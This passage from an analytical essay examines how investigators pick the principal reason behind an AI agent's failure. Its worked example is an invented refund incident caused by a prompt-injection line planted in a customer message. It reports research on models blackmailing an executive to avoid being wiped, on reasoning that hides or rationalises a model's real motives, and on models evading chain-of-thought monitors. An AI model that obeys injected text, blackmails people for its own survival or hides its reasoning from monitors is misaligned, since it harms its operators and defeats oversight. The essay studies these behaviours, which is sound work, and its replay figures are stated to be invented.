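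Even when everyone agrees on a baseline and a list of factors, Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.40 are a weak basis for calling the line "principal". With two factors, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between their effects alone, which here is 85% minus 80%. With 100 replays of each condition, the margin of error on that gap would be about ten points, and reducing it to five would take about 440 replays of each. More replays could show that the line has a slightly larger effect, but not that a five-point lead makes it the reason and the memory a mere contributor.

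Near-ties also occur in real data. Chaduvula and colleagues labelled airline customer-service runs by which rules the agent had broken, trained a simple model to predict success from these labels, and applied SHAP to that model. The three highest scores were 0.473 for following the user's intent, 0.422 for keeping track of the situation and 0.415 for using tools correctly. Runs with tool errors succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%), so a high score did not mean that breaking the rule was harmful. The researchers found the scores useful for describing many runs together, but not for finding what went wrong in a particular one.

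A benchmark with one correct answer per run can make the choice of cause look more definite than it is. An annotator labeling order A-17 under Chen and colleagues' rule would have to choose either the line or the memory, and a method that ranked the other first would count as wrong. Their third reason for the rule is that annotators would agree less if they could name several causes. That is a good practical reason, but it also suggests that some runs have no single root cause. Chen and colleagues accept that some of their trajectories may have other plausible attributions.

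Experts disagree about which steps contribute to a failure when they are free to do so. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement may reflect different standards for what counts as an error. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting by writing code.

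*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked annotators for one decisive step. Their independent choices had an agreement score of 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the cases until they agreed on every one. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the final labels no longer show which cases were close. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing more than one responsible step, because failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound.

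### Ranking as triage

The scores can still help someone decide where to look first. Liu and colleagues' best single model put the correct source first in 57% of cases and in the top five in 87%. For their weakest model, the figures were 38% and 84%. A developer with a log of forty steps can check five of them fairly quickly, and the order of those five matters little. Similarly, In and colleagues recommend that developers start with the steps that the most reviewers marked and work down the list.

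The Shapley value is especially useful here because it gives credit to a factor even when another could have taken its place. Someone who tested only single removals for order A-17 might dismiss both texts, but their scores of 0.45 and 0.40 show that both deserve attention.

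## The norm-based account: the factor that departed from what was expected

On the norm-based account, the principal reason is the contributing factor that departed from a norm, meaning either what usually happens or what ought to happen. A ranked list of factors still leaves an investigator with several candidates, and most people would choose among them without any arithmetic. They might say that the payment system and the customer's complaint were ordinary, whereas a planted command and a refund tool with no limit were not.

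### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré gave this idea its classic legal form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Judges repeatedly said that they identified causes by common sense, and Hart and Honoré wanted to find the principles behind it. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) retells their example of a fire. People say that a short circuit, lightning or a dropped cigarette caused the fire, not oxygen, though the fire needed oxygen too. In a laboratory that deliberately excludes oxygen, however, someone could sensibly say that oxygen caused the fire. What counts as normal also depends on custom, so driving in the dark without lights can count as the cause of an accident because drivers normally use them.

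Hart and Honoré also held, as a separate principle for choices, that a free and deliberate human act aimed at a result is an especially strong candidate for its cause, even if everybody expected the act. Whoever planted the line in the customer's message acted in this way, so the principle favours naming that act as the cause. Whether it also relieves the shop of liability is a separate legal question. The agent's own decision to pay would not qualify, because the principle was written for human acts.

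They believed that the line between causes and mere conditions was often a matter of fact, not legal policy, as Lipton notes in *Causation Outside the Law*. Their evidence was their own sense of how people talk, and critics replied that lawyers may talk differently from everyone else. Summers argues that experiments have since supported both principles, while also showing that the principles need refinement.

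### The professor and the pens

In a central experiment, Knobe and Fraser gave participants a story about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite her emails. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds none left. Each participant rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) reports average ratings of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

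The problem would not have arisen without both acts, so the counterfactual and necessity accounts give no reason to prefer either. The acts differ only in whether the rule allowed them. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people were less inclined to name the professor when researchers changed the story to let professors take pens too. In another version, assistants had permission but never took pens, while professors had no permission but always did. People still tended to name the professor, so rarity alone does not explain the effect.

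Hitchcock and Knobe think that choosing causes in this way is useful because it directs people to good repairs. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, but thinking about how much she drank the night before would help her more. Suppose a journal's reviewer rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times per page. Sending the next paper to someone else would keep working, whereas writing without "and" would help only with this reviewer. In the pen example, it would be unfair to stop the assistant from taking pens so that the professor could keep taking them. In a factory where oiling a machine is Lauren's job and not Jane's, making Jane do it might disrupt her other work. When Lauren forgot and the machine broke down, people's agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown averaged 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.37 for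 Jane.

The norm-based account is especially useful for absences. The counterfactual account could not distinguish the missing limit from other absent safeguards, such as a manager watching every conversation. Shop policy required approval for large refunds but not constant supervision, and this gives some reason to pick the missing limit. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) also uses norms to explain why people single out some failures to act and ignore the rest.

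But abnormality is only a rough guide to what to fix, as Hitchcock and Knobe accept. The injected line is the oddest thing in the conversation, yet filtering it out would achieve little while the memory, which may be a routine part of the shop's business, still prompts refunds. A developer who wants to prevent refunds would learn more from the replays than from asking which factor departed from a norm.

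### How often people imagine an alternative

Icard and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They propose that people judge whether C caused an outcome by imagining many versions of the event. In versions without C, people check whether the outcome would have failed to happen (necessity). In versions with C, they check whether C would still have produced it under somewhat different conditions (sufficiency). This gives

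strength of C = [1 − P(C)] × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

where P(C) is the share of imagined versions that include C. The more common or acceptable C is, the higher this share.

Suppose the outcome needs both C and another factor, A. C's necessity is then 1, and its sufficiency is P(A), because C works only when A is present. The formula becomes 1 − P(C)[1 − P(A)], so a less normal C is a stronger cause, as with the professor. C should also seem weaker when A is abnormal, as earlier experiments had found. If either factor is enough on its own, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C), and breaking a rule should make someone seem *less* of a cause.

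Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier theory that predicted this reversal. They tested it with four stories, including one in which Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. The versions of this story differ in whether one person is enough to set off the detector or two are needed, and in whether Billy has permission to be there. Across the four stories, 426 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

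| | Billy broke a rule | Billy broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needed both people | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Either person was enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment, with unlikely events in place of forbidden ones, produced the same reversal.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, offer a rival formula. They hold that people imagine versions that are likely but also close to what happened. The chance of imagining a factor at value x is

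s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x),

where Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of x, δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 otherwise, and s measures how closely people stick to the facts. A value of 0.73 fitted their experiments best. In simple cases, C's strength is the correlation between C and the outcome across the imagined versions.

The two formulas agree about most stories with two factors, so Quillien and Lucas invented a game with four urns. Two of the urns each held one coloured ball among ten, and the other two each held nine among ten. A player drew a coloured ball from every urn, though three would have been enough to win. No single draw was necessary, so Icard and colleagues' formula implies people should give more credit to the likely draws. The correlation formula implies they should give more credit to the unlikely ones, and participants did, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale.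 That study had only 37 participants, and Icard and colleagues' formula fitted one of the later experiments better, but overall the evidence favours the correlation formula.

However, people do not always choose the rarest factor. In another game, a player needed coloured balls from two of three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player drew a coloured ball from all three, and people rated the 50% draw highest.

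Both formulas give a surprising answer for order A-17 in the version without chance, where either the line or the memory is enough on its own as long as the tool has no limit. Suppose the line has a normality of 0.1 and the memory 0.9, and both formulas use these figures as probabilities. Someone thinking about the shop's policy might give the missing limit a normality of 0.1, while someone thinking about how the tool has always worked might give it 0.9.

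| Factor | Icard and colleagues, limit at 0.1 | Quillien and Lucas, limit at 0.1 | Icard and colleagues, limit at 0.9 | Quillien and Lucas, limit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Injected line | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The injected line always ranks last, because the memory would have led to a refund without the line and is the more normal of the two factors. Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts favours the line instead. Two people could therefore both claim to follow the norm-based account and still disagree.

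These are calculations, and people might answer differently. Icard and colleagues tested their formula only on stories with two factors. Quillien and Lucas left most chains of events for later work, and an agent's run is a long chain. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) has since covered a situation that involves chance and both near and distant causes. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as the leading models in that situation.

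### Whether norms belong to causation or to blame

Some philosophers think that norms affect only how people talk about causes. On the egalitarian view, which Bebb and Beebee discuss in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, everything an effect depends on is equally its cause, much as Mill thought. The best argument for this view is that a norm can change while the events stay the same. Suppose the shop's owners had repealed the approval policy the night before, without changing the tool or the agent's instructions. Every replay would give the same percentages, so it would be odd to say that the missing limit had stopped being a cause.

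On this side of the dispute, people who name the rule-breaker may really be assigning blame. *Two types of typicality* defends the related view that when people say someone "caused" an outcome, they usually mean something closer to "was responsible for" it.

Hitchcock and Knobe answer with cases in which nobody is to blame for the outcome. They surveyed 3,422 people, including 327 philosophy professors or people with philosophy doctorates. In one story, a hospital forbids the use of a drug for kidney problems. A pharmacist and a doctor both have to sign before a patient can have it, the doctor signs despite the ban, and the patient recovers. Agreement that the doctor caused the recovery averaged 3.9 out of 7, against 2.5 for the pharmacist. In another story, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire both touch its battery, though only the black one is supposed to. The red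 wire scored 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers' answers followed the same pattern.

The reversal in Icard and colleagues' experiments is also hard to explain by blame, since participants judged the person who broke the rule to be less of a cause when either person's action alone was enough to produce the outcome. Icard and colleagues grant that blame may still play a part, because rule-breaking made less difference in the one story with a good outcome.

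These results are good evidence that people's causal judgments involve more than blame. They do not answer the argument about the repealed policy, because people's judgments could depend on norms even if causation itself does not. Whether causation depends on norms matters less for choosing a principal reason, because Hitchcock and Knobe accept that all the factors are equal in the pattern of dependence, so both sides need something else to single one out.

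### When one of the contributors is an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to generate money. In their first study, 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 out of 100 and the user's at 42.2. The norm-based account explains this easily, since the user's request was innocent. But the AI also acted last, and intent and foreseeability came up more often (26%) than broken norms (18%) in participants' written explanations.

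A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided | Causal rating of the AI | Causal rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 |

When the user ordered the hacking, people rated the user higher than the AI, even though both had broken a norm and the AI was closer to the theft. Norm-breaking alone cannot explain this. Hart and Honoré's principle about choice explains it better, and Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that people saw the AI as a tool under the user's control.

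People may also apply different standards to humans and machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants rated the human as more of a cause even when both did the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. An investigator relying on these intuitions might give a different reason for the refund depending on whether a clerk or a program paid it.

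### Whose norm counts

Several parties departed from some norm in order A-17, and the choice of norm decides which departure matters.

| Norm | What departs from it | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens in the shop's conversations | The injected line | Whoever planted it |
| The shop's policy | The payment without approval | The agent, or whoever set up the tool |
| The developer's specification, if it tells the model not to let customers override a shop's rules | The agent's obedience to the line | The developer |
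| The law | The line, if it amounts to fraud, but perhaps not the payment, if the customer had a right to the money | Whoever planted the line |

The shop's policy, seemingly the obvious norm to apply, requires a manager's approval but does not require the tool to enforce this. On a strict reading, between the agent and the tool, only the agent departed from the policy. To name the tool's missing limit as the departure, an investigator needs a separate norm about how refund tools should be built, perhaps from the shop's design documents.

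Statistical normality is no clearer, because breaking a rule becomes normal for an agent that does it often enough. An unapproved refund would be unusual for human staff, but it is routine for this agent, which pays in 80% of conversations that contain the memory alone.

Hitchcock and Knobe assume that people combine frequency and rules into one overall sense of what is normal. That may describe ordinary judgment well, but it does not help an investigator rank a shop's policy against a developer's specification. Whoever writes the norms also strongly influences the verdict. For example, the improvement in Du and Chen's software came from rules about each agent's duties. A sensible precaution is to use only norms written before the run, for a party who could have followed them.

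### Harm within the rules

That precaution has a drawback when an agent does harm without breaking any stated rule. Suppose the shop fixes its tool, no more injected lines arrive, and the agent then pays 400 refunds of $95 each to customers whose orders came on time. The shop loses $38,000, though every payment was below the limit. Replays might show that the memory about high ratings led to the refunds, but an investigator looking for a broken rule would find none.

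The investigator could pick something slightly unusual, such as a busy week, or appeal to an unwritten norm, such as that a sensible employee would notice the total. The unwritten norm may well be right, but once people know about a loss, they can nearly always think of a norm that would have prevented it. The fault may also lie in the policy, which limited single refunds but not the daily total. An investigator who measures everything against that policy will never name it as the reason.

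## The reason the agent acted on, and whether its own words reveal it

The agent that pays 400 refunds of $95 breaks no rule, but the shop's owners would still want to know what it was trying to do. They can't learn this from a missing limit or a gap in the policy, because the agent may never have considered either. On the last of the six accounts, the principal reason has to be a goal or belief that the agent acted on. The owners could look for it in what the agent wrote, though recent experiments show that agents' written reasons can be incomplete or wrong.

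### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson gave the standard version of this account in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that the primary reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire or a principle, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Unknown to her, the light also warns a burglar outside, so she warns him without having a reason to. Similarly, an agent that breaks shop policy by paying a refund may have had a reason to please the customer but none to break the policy.

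Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of actions without causing them. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The person who vacuums early in the morning has two reasons that both make sense of the vacuuming. Davidson argued that if the person acted for only one of them, the difference must be that this one caused the action. So the account needs causal evidence as much as the others do, and it also restricts what kind of thing the cause can be.

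G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that". In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. An agent's run can have the same structure if the agent looks up a customer's order so that it can pay a refund, and pays the refund to earn a good rating. But Anscombe noted that some motives, such as revenge and gratitude, are backward-looking, meaning that the person acts because of something that has already happened. An agent that pays because it was told to in a message may be closer to this.

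Anscombe imagined a man who buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but only the man's list guides the shopping. An agent's written reasoning could be like either list, and nobody can tell which just by reading it.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson later described a problem for his own theory in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The usual answer is that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

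Something similar could happen to an agent. Suppose the memory about ratings leads the agent to write many pages about how to earn a good rating. These pages push the approval rule out of the text the model can still read, and the agent then pays because it sees a complaint and a refund tool. The goal of a good rating caused the payment, but the agent did not pay in order to get one. Deleting the memory would prevent this payment, just as it would if the agent had paid to get the rating. A large effect in the replays is therefore not enough to show that an investigator has found the acting reason.

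### Ward and colleagues' definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition of intention that can be calculated. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

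For the formal version, let π be the policy that the agent followed, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some alternative,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y as π would have made it),

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. EU is expected utility, the value that the agent expects to get. The full definition also restricts each outcome to the circumstances in which the agent's choice mattered. A spy who uses signals to steer submarines into a minefield does not intend the result when a signal fails and a submarine goes there by chance.

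Suppose the refund agent values a good rating at 3 and breaking the policy at −1. Paying the refund brings both a good rating and a calm customer, while refusing normally brings neither. The table gives the value of each option if a calm customer is worth 2 to the agent, and if a calm customer is worth 0.5.

| Option | Calm customer worth 2 | Calm customer worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | 2.5 |
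| Refuse, with neither outcome certain | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, with a good rating certain | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse, with a calm customer certain | 2 | 0.5 |
| Refuse, with both certain | 5 | 3.5 |

If a calm customer is worth 2, refusing is as good as paying only when a good rating and a calm customer are both certain, so the agent intends both. If a calm customer is worth 0.5, a certain good rating is enough to make refusing as good as paying, so the agent intends only the rating. In that second case, the agent could truthfully write that it wanted to calm the customer, even though that was not why it paid.

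The definition depends on what the agent believes. In an example Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend the death he caused. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in Halpern's sense.

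This definition does not fully solve the problem of deviant chains. It starts from a decision, so it excludes the climber only if someone has already judged that the loosening of the grip was not a decision. A language model produces all of its text by the same sampling process, and it is often unclear which parts count as decisions. The definition also covers only one decision, although Ward and colleagues allow that decision to be the choice of a policy for many steps.

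Nobody can read an agent's utilities and beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which an observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent would act optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. They think GPT-4 approximately meets these conditions. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it kept hinting after the user said "apple" but stopped once the user said "banana".

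A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. An edit meant to guarantee one outcome can also change the agent's beliefs or goals.

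### Whether a language model has reasons at all

Any system that adjusts to its surroundings can pass the behavioural test. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to say that it has intentions.

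This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, applies a similar idea to a self-driving car. Researchers list the desires the car might have and measure its intention to fulfil each one by the probability that it will do so from its current state. They can then say that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. Montese points out that a high probability may mean only that the outcome was easy to reach.

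Montese also doubts that such explanations are reliable for agents that contain language models, because these models learn to predict the next token and not what language means. This reason is weak by itself, since we can't tell what a system can do just from how it was trained. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction but produced animals that want food and company.

A more serious objection is that a goal should explain behaviour in more than one situation. If the refund agent pays whenever paying improves its rating, asks for approval when that works better, and stops caring once its rating can no longer change, "it wanted a good rating" explains a great deal. If its behaviour changes with trivial changes in wording, no goal will predict it well, and an investigator may have to conclude that the agent had no acting reason. A philosopher who thinks a goal must be an internal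 state, not just a pattern in behaviour, would want more evidence even in the first case.

Investigators can test an agent's stated reason without settling this dispute. If the agent says it paid because the customer was upset, that implies something would have been different had the customer not been upset, and investigators can check that.

### Resampling the sentence that states the reason

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) runs such a check on a well-known blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. It reads company emails and learns that Kyle Johnson, the technology chief, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models that go on to blackmail Johnson often write sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which look like plain statements of their reason.

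The researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence in the reasoning, they kept everything before it and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence S is then

D_KL[ p(response | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(response | S) ],

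where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The calculation includes only continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from S.

By this measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. But models often restated the removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each continuation for the closest match to the original sentence, resampled from there, and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. They call the number of rounds the sentence's *resilience*. They also recalculated the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appeared later.

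Self-preservation sentences were the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which for an outcome with two possibilities is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences work more like rationalisations than causes.

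The method itself may partly explain the result for plans. A continuation that never mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with the model sending one, so selecting such continuations favours endings without blackmail. This does not weaken the result for self-preservation, where the effect was small.

It is less clear what that small effect implies about the model's goal. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves in place the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. If the model was already trying to survive, it could continue to do so without writing the sentence. Macar and colleagues call their result a "null finding" and do not claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. They do think it is evidence against self-preservation, because a model in a complex situation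 may need to write down its goals to reason with them.

Investigators who test a sentence's effect by replacing it with one they wrote themselves may get misleading results. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences had little effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail.

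Reasoning can also leave out an influence without containing an obvious falsehood. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, the researchers took a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it 100 times at each stage. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affected many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted runs.

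The refund agent's reasoning could have been influenced in the same way. The memory about ratings might have led it to dwell on the customer's feelings, and those thoughts might have helped cause the refund. Its sentence about the upset customer would then be a step towards the refund, but it would leave out why the agent was thinking about the customer's feelings.

### Testing explanations with edited prompts

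Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if someone changed the prompt. Their software, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation.

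Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The mistake had a cause, the parameter names, but no acting reason, because Gemma did not make it in order to achieve anything.

CHIVE also found stated reasons that failed the test. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Another user asked for an alternate history with Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him.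 With a fictional name in place of Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared in 3 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common such cases are.

Asking a model afterwards why it acted did not help much either. Five other models tried to predict the effects of edits on two Qwen models' behaviour, and they did no better with the Qwen models' explanations than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a study by Mayne and colleagues, in which models' explanations improved predictions of how those models classified rows of data, so the value of self-explanations may depend on the task.

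Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. To test whether language models have a similar advantage, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. Both models are small, and earlier experiments with planted hints had mixed results.

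Researchers can also try to bypass a model's words by reading its internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this:

- an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in ordinary prose
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active features with short descriptions

A Claude Opus 4.8 agent read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The right answer was yes when the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no when the change was at most 15 points. The agent predicted no better with up to five tool calls than from the transcript alone. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after a night of automated attempts to improve how the agent used the tools.

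The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason therefore still matters. Even if a tool showed that the refund agent represented the customer as upset, an investigator would not know whether the agent paid for that reason.

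Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this result in their summary. Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, whereas these tools are most useful when no clean edit exists. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Developers also often use the tools to find out what a model believed, which is valuable even if it does not predict an edit's effect.

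But beliefs often matter because of what they imply about causes. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence.

Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models. Most of the case studies there do not show what someone could have learned from the transcript alone, so readers usually cannot tell how much evidence the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools for evidence about a model's internal states that no other method can obtain.

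### How much models still write down

Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that people can monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although the opportunity may not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs.

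One reason to trust written reasoning is that a model has to work through a hard problem in writing, so the steps that matter are likely to appear there. Newer models need to do this less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem could be before models failed to solve it without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

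Deciding whether to pay a refund is much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. The agent could easily have made the decision without writing down its real reason, so its stated reason is weaker evidence than the steps of a long calculation would be.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. By December, AISI had found that recent models could leave out specified content more successfully than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models told to do this, and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about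 its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

Training could also teach a model which reasons to leave out. If a developer penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning them but keep taking them, and anyone who relied on the reasoning would overestimate how much the model had improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An investigator should therefore find out how a model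 was trained before treating its silence about a reason as evidence that it didn't have that reason.

### The upset customer

The replays of order A-17 have not yet varied the customer's mood. Suppose an investigator now varies it, and also tests the goals the agent might have had, making each change both in the conditions of the actual run and with the memory alone. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

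| Change | Refund rate with line and memory | Refund rate with memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| The customer writes calmly | 89% | 78% |
| Resampling keeps sentences about an upset customer out of the reasoning | 89% | 77% |
| A colleague has already calmed the customer | 88% | 77% |
| The customer has already left a top rating | 86% | 12% |

Neither the customer's distress nor the sentence about it makes much difference in either column. The second column matters because the injected line in the first could hide the effect of anything else there. The agent's statement that the customer was upset may be true, but it explains the payment poorly.

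When it has only the memory, the agent seems to give refunds to get the rating, because it nearly always stops once it has one. A customer who leaves a top rating is probably no longer upset, which could also explain why the agent stops, but calming the customer without a rating lowered the refund rate by only three points.

The actual run is harder to explain. Securing the rating in advance lowers the refund rate only to 86%, about the same as with the line alone, so the agent probably also pays because the message tells it to. Ward and colleagues' test is not well suited to checking this, because it works by guaranteeing an outcome in advance, and obedience is a response to an earlier instruction. The only outcome to guarantee would be the refund itself, which would leave the agent nothing to do whatever its goal was. The replays suggest that the agent had two reasons to pay, each usually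 enough without the other. They do not show which one it acted on in the actual run, and its written reasoning mentions neither.

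## What incident investigations have found

As with order A-17, people who investigate actual misbehaviour by AI models cannot simply trust the written reasoning. Most read the reasoning for possible motives, then change the model's situation and see whether its behaviour changes. They seldom say which account of the principal reason they follow, but they use the counterfactual account's tests to look for the acting reason. In one prominent case, a company withdrew its first explanation because of such tests.

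### Why some models resist being shut down

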